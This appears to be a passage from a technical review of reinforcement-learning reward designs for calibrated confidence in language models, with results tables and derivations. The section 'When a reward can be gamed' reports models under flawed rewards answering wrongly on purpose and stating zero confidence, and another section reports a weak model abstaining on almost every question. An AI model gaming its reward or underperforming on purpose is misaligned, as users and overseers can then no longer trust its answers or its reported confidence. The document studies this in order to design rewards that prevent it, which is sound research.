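A negative inner product means that a small step to improve one objective worsens the other. The inner product is negative if the model is overconfident, so raising $C$ increases the loss, and if right responses tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance is positive. The derivation assumes both.

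For example, suppose a model is right on half its attempts at a question and states 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, average confidence rises by 1 point, even though the calibration objective is meant to lower it.

But the same step raises accuracy by 10 points, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to 26. The derivation omits this effect because it holds accuracy fixed when differentiating the calibration loss. If accuracy varies too and the loss is the squared gap, the inner product becomes $2(C-a)\,[\text{Var}(R)-\text{Cov}(R,\phi)]$. This is never negative for an overconfident model, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its average can't rise by more than accuracy does. The derivation therefore doesn't show that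 improving accuracy makes an overconfident model worse calibrated.

### Where a combined reward slows learning

RLCR's formula explains the conflict better. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The difference, $2q$, moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. Under a plain 0/1 reward, the difference is always 1. Under RLCR it is 1.8 at 90% confidence, so the Brier penalty helps accuracy when the model is overconfident. At 10% confidence it is only 0.2. This becomes a problem once the model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions, because it then gains little reward from getting them right.

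The results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* fit this account. The table compares three versions of Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO, RLCR and the paper's own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). All three had to state a confidence.

| Measure | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
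| Accuracy, AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Average accuracy, five maths sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Average ECE, five maths sets | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |

RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on the three easier sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, which are the hardest. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this pattern is suggestive at best. On average, RLCR was about 1 point less accurate than GRPO when GRPO had to state a confidence, which it wasn't trained to do. When GRPO didn't have to, it averaged 60.4%, about 4 points above RLCR.

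The reward gap between a right and a wrong answer, $2q$, is positive at any confidence $q$ above zero, so unlimited training would reach the optimum in Damani and colleagues' theorem. A real run stops long before that, and the small gap on hard questions, where confidence is low, leaves more of them unsolved. Giving the Brier penalty a weight $k$ below 1 should help, because the gap becomes $1-k+2kq$ and reporting honest confidence still maximizes expected reward. With $k=0.5$, the gap at 10% confidence would be 0.6 instead of 0.2.

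### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

DCPO avoids the problem by keeping the two rewards separate instead of adding them. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A mask applies an advantage based only on correctness to the tokens in the reasoning block, and one based only on calibration to those in the confidence block. Yaldiz and colleagues' separate loss for the label token follows the same principle.

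DCPO also changes the target for the confidence. A single right or wrong result is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, so the target is the average of the rollout's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of its group. If two of eight rollouts on the divisor question are right, the group's accuracy is 0.25, so the target is 0.625 for the right rollouts and 0.125 for the wrong ones. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the confidence and the target.

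The paper's optimality theorem assumes a proper scoring rule, but this reward isn't one, as *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which. The target is 0.85 after a right attempt and 0.35 after a wrong one, so the average absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target is smallest if the model always states 85%. At a 30% success rate, the best report is 15%. The reward therefore favours overstating confidence when the model is usually right and understating it when the model is usually wrong.

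If group accuracy alone were the target, 70% would be the best report, but that version had a higher average ECE (0.209 compared with 0.128). It had the lowest ECE of all the methods on MATH-500 (0.038) but did badly on AIME 2024 and 2025 (0.330 and 0.433). The training problems may have been easy enough that group accuracy was rarely near zero, so the model got little practice at stating very low confidence.

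When the experimenters merged DCPO's rewards into one, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This shows that separation matters for DCPO's reward, though merging might do less harm with a proper reward. On three programming tests, DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.175, compared with 51.4% and 0.287 for GRPO and 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR. In both subjects, DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, and the two are nearly equal on calibration.

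### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A stricter form of separation does not train the answers. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers a question, and the trainer then treats that answer as fixed text. The model adds a confidence from 0 to 10, and PPO updates only those tokens, with the log score as the reward. The log score can reward a model for giving deliberately wrong answers, but here the model can't change its answer to earn more reward.

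On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this method cut the ECE of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A separate classifier trained on the same model's hidden states had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.817). Measuring agreement among samples gave an AUROC of 0.821 but required sampling many responses per question. The method also raised AUROC to between 0.86 and 0.91 in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, though ECE stayed as high as 0.148 in one of them.

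These are the best calibration figures of any reward design here, but the problem is easier. The questions need recall rather than long reasoning, and the model doesn't get better at answering them. That may be enough for a developer who has already finished RLVR, since confidence can be trained in a separate last stage.

### When a reward can be gamed

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe when the model learns to answer and to state confidence together. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A reward can't be gamed if it meets three conditions:

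1. $f$ never falls as confidence rises, and $g$ never rises.
2. $c\,f'(c)+(1-c)\,g'(c)=0$, so a model whose chance of being right is $c$ gains nothing by shading its report up or down.
3. $f(0)\ge g(0)$, so at the lowest confidence a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Designers tend to miss the third condition. An honest model with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. By the second condition, this changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. If that rate is negative anywhere, a model can increase its expected reward by becoming less accurate. Because $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the rate is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check that it isn't negative there.

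RLCR only just meets the condition, since a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the condition, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. If the model gives its best answer and honestly states its chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence. A correctness reward plus the log score has the same flaw, and the model needs a higher chance of being right to break even.

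Tan and colleagues then looked for this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it without the standard-deviation division, using HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Can it be gamed? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
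| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts, and some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult maths problems, but neither lowered it by more than about 1 point on the original HotpotQA, with all its paragraphs. A flawed reward therefore lets a model score higher by gaming it, but the model may not discover how. This may be why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they tried the log score on HotpotQA. When Tan and colleagues used the log score or the Brier score with no correctness reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset, so *Rewarding Doubt* depends on keeping the answers fixed.

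The log score is easy to make safe. If its weight is $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at any given confidence above 1/203. Limiting confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 then removes the incentive to cheat. Even without that limit, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA with the lighter weight stayed within half a point of the correctness-only figures.

### From one threshold to all of them

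Tan and colleagues show that error penalties and calibration rewards belong to the same family of remedies. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the stated-threshold experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which the model loses $t/(1-t)$ points for an error at a threshold of $t$. He and colleagues later tried to repair this experiment.

He and colleagues blamed that method's failure to behave differently at different thresholds on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But the original experimenters trained by default with PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, and named only one model as an exception, a variant that states its confidence. He and colleagues' own runs support their diagnosis well, but it may not explain the original failure.

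Suppose the model states a confidence $c$, and the grader then draws a threshold at random and counts the answer only if $c$ is above it. If $w(t)$ is the weight on each threshold, the average rewards are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Any non-negative weighting for which these integrals are finite gives a reward that can't be gamed. With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the integrals are $1-(1-c)^2$ and $-c^2$, which is the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR is therefore like training with an error penalty whose threshold varies and is hidden from the model, with low thresholds more common than high ones.

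The weighting also determines which mistakes in confidence are penalized more. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. Under RLCR, stating either 90% or 50% lowers expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. If all thresholds have equal weight, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05, so a model that can't be exactly calibrated should lean towards underconfidence. More weight on low thresholds has the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards along this range. The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models, and overconfidence generally shrank as the rewards put more weight on high thresholds. One pairing of model and dataset was an exception, which they attribute to badly formatted responses.

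A reward that leans towards caution can evidently be a poor one to train on, even when it is safe and has the right optimum. On the easier part of the difficult maths set, the equal-weight reward reached 33.1% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for RLCR and 53.1% for correctness alone. Gaming can't be the reason, because the equal-weight reward meets all three conditions. Its push towards right answers is $-\ln(1-q)$, about half of RLCR's at low confidence, which probably slows early learning further.

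### Paying for "I don't know"

The path training takes matters even more when a model learns to abstain. A common design gives abstentions a fixed reward between those for wrong and right answers. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested abstention rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths with a reward of 0.5 or 0.8, it abstained on nearly every training question. Qwen3-8B, which is much better at maths, hardly abstained.

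They call this an advantage bias and say that abstention gets a negative advantage in strong models because the group's average reward is high. By their formula, this happens exactly when the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the abstention reward, which is when it should answer. The weaker model's failure is the real problem. When most of its attempts are wrong, abstaining is the best immediate choice, but a model that always abstains never finds right answers to learn from.

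Their remedy is Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization, which shares the abbreviation UCPO with Lochab and colleagues' unrelated method. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention's advantage is calculated separately, by multiplying a right answer's advantage by a factor that depends on the group. The factor is positive when abstentions are rare and errors common, and turns negative as abstentions accumulate.

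This stops the collapse, but it doesn't teach the model a clear rule for when to abstain. If the model's accuracy when it answers a question stays at 50%, the formula balances when it abstains 44% of the time. At 90% accuracy it still abstains 22% of the time, and at 10% accuracy it abstains 72% of the time. A user who asks the same question twice could easily get an answer once and a refusal the other time.

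On two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, 79.7% of Qwen3-8B's attempted answers were correct after this training, compared with 73.5% after GRPO. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 15%, while correct answers fell from 72.5% to 64%. For Llama, correct answers fell from 49% to 36%. On maths, Qwen3-8B lost only about 2 points. The new model tended to decline questions that were harder for the GRPO model, which got 46% of them right, compared with 73% overall. It also declined 61% of questions with missing information or no definite answer, whereas the GRPO model declined none.

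### Stating several answers at once

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the RLVR model's confidences in rival answers often summed to more than 1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, address this by having Qwen3-8B write several different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. If a question has only one right answer, a format reward also requires the confidences to sum to at most 1. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

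Averaging over three answers gives each Brier penalty a weight of one third. By the earlier formula, the incentive to answer correctly never falls below two thirds, so hard questions should affect this design less than RLCR.

On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can be valid, the model gave an average of 0.77 valid diagnoses per response, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model. But its first answer was valid only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for RLCR. On programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose from 27% to 48%, and the model used about half as many tokens. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the full set of answers. The method suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities better than one who wants a single best guess.

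### Rewarding agreement with oneself

Every reward discussed so far compares the model's confidence with the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google (2026) mainly compare it with the model's own consistency. They ask the model to state its confidence after each sentence and reward it for matching that confidence to how often its other samples agree with the sentence. They also give smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration.

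The model also predicts what share of its own confidence scores will match. If a response is better than average at matching, the method multiplies that part of its advantage by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how accurate the prediction was. Liu and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 factual questions and tested it on ten datasets. Its average faithfulness score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.54 to 0.83, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 57%. The same training without self-assessment reached a faithfulness score of only 0.51, with 59% accuracy. Self-assessment helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much less, with scores of 0.84 with it and 0.77 without it, and accuracy was about the same. The headline 63% gain in faithfulness over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore comes from Qwen3-8B, the one model on which the ordinary version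 failed.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful by this measure. Rewards based on truth may end up teaching much the same thing, so this flaw may not be a strong reason to prefer them.

### Does the learned confidence generalise?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what the predictions tracked. The models answered multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. Yax and colleagues recorded the probability each model assigned to the right option, then trained small additions to the network, including a linear probe, to predict that probability before the model answered. The training minimised squared error directly and used no reinforcement learning.

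Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics that were not in the training data. Part of that gain may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

The predictions followed two different signals, accuracy and consistency, where consistency means how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option, right or wrong. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on new kinds of arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When it was trained on medicine and tested on new medical topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

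Yax and colleagues suspected that distance from the training data was the cause, because the arithmetic categories resemble each other far more than ophthalmology resembles other branches of medicine. Models trained on arithmetic did switch to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions steadily tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like those in training. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

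Their explanation is that a model can assess its own consistency on any question, but needs feedback on similar questions to learn where it tends to be wrong. Consistency is a good proxy for accuracy when errors come from the model varying its answers, but it fails when the model has learned something false. Suppose a model puts 95% of its probability on one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency score is 0.82, but its chance of being right is under 2%. Confidence that tracks consistency will be high here, just as it would be if the model knew the answer.

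Rewards based on the truth can therefore correct confidently repeated errors on familiar kinds of questions but miss them elsewhere. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' training generalized so well from one dataset to ten, since it mostly taught the signal that transfers. It also fits the fall in *Rewarding Doubt*'s AUROC from 0.859 on TriviaQA to 0.665 on medical exam questions and 0.639 on commonsense ones, though those tests differ in other ways. Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't measure agreement among samples on the new datasets, so we can't tell whether the trained confidence still added anything to it there.

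The finding may not carry over fully to reasoning models. A model that reasons first can catch a false belief by checking it, and Yax and colleagues excluded reasoning on purpose. If the finding does carry over, outcome training could also undo the effect of an earlier calibration reward. When outcome training makes a model repeat its most common answer more often on unfamiliar questions, whether or not that answer is right, any confidence based on consistency will rise too, even if it was correctly set before. A hospital that wants to know when a model is confidently wrong about eye disease would need labelled questions about eye disease, or a check that doesn't rely on the model's own beliefs.
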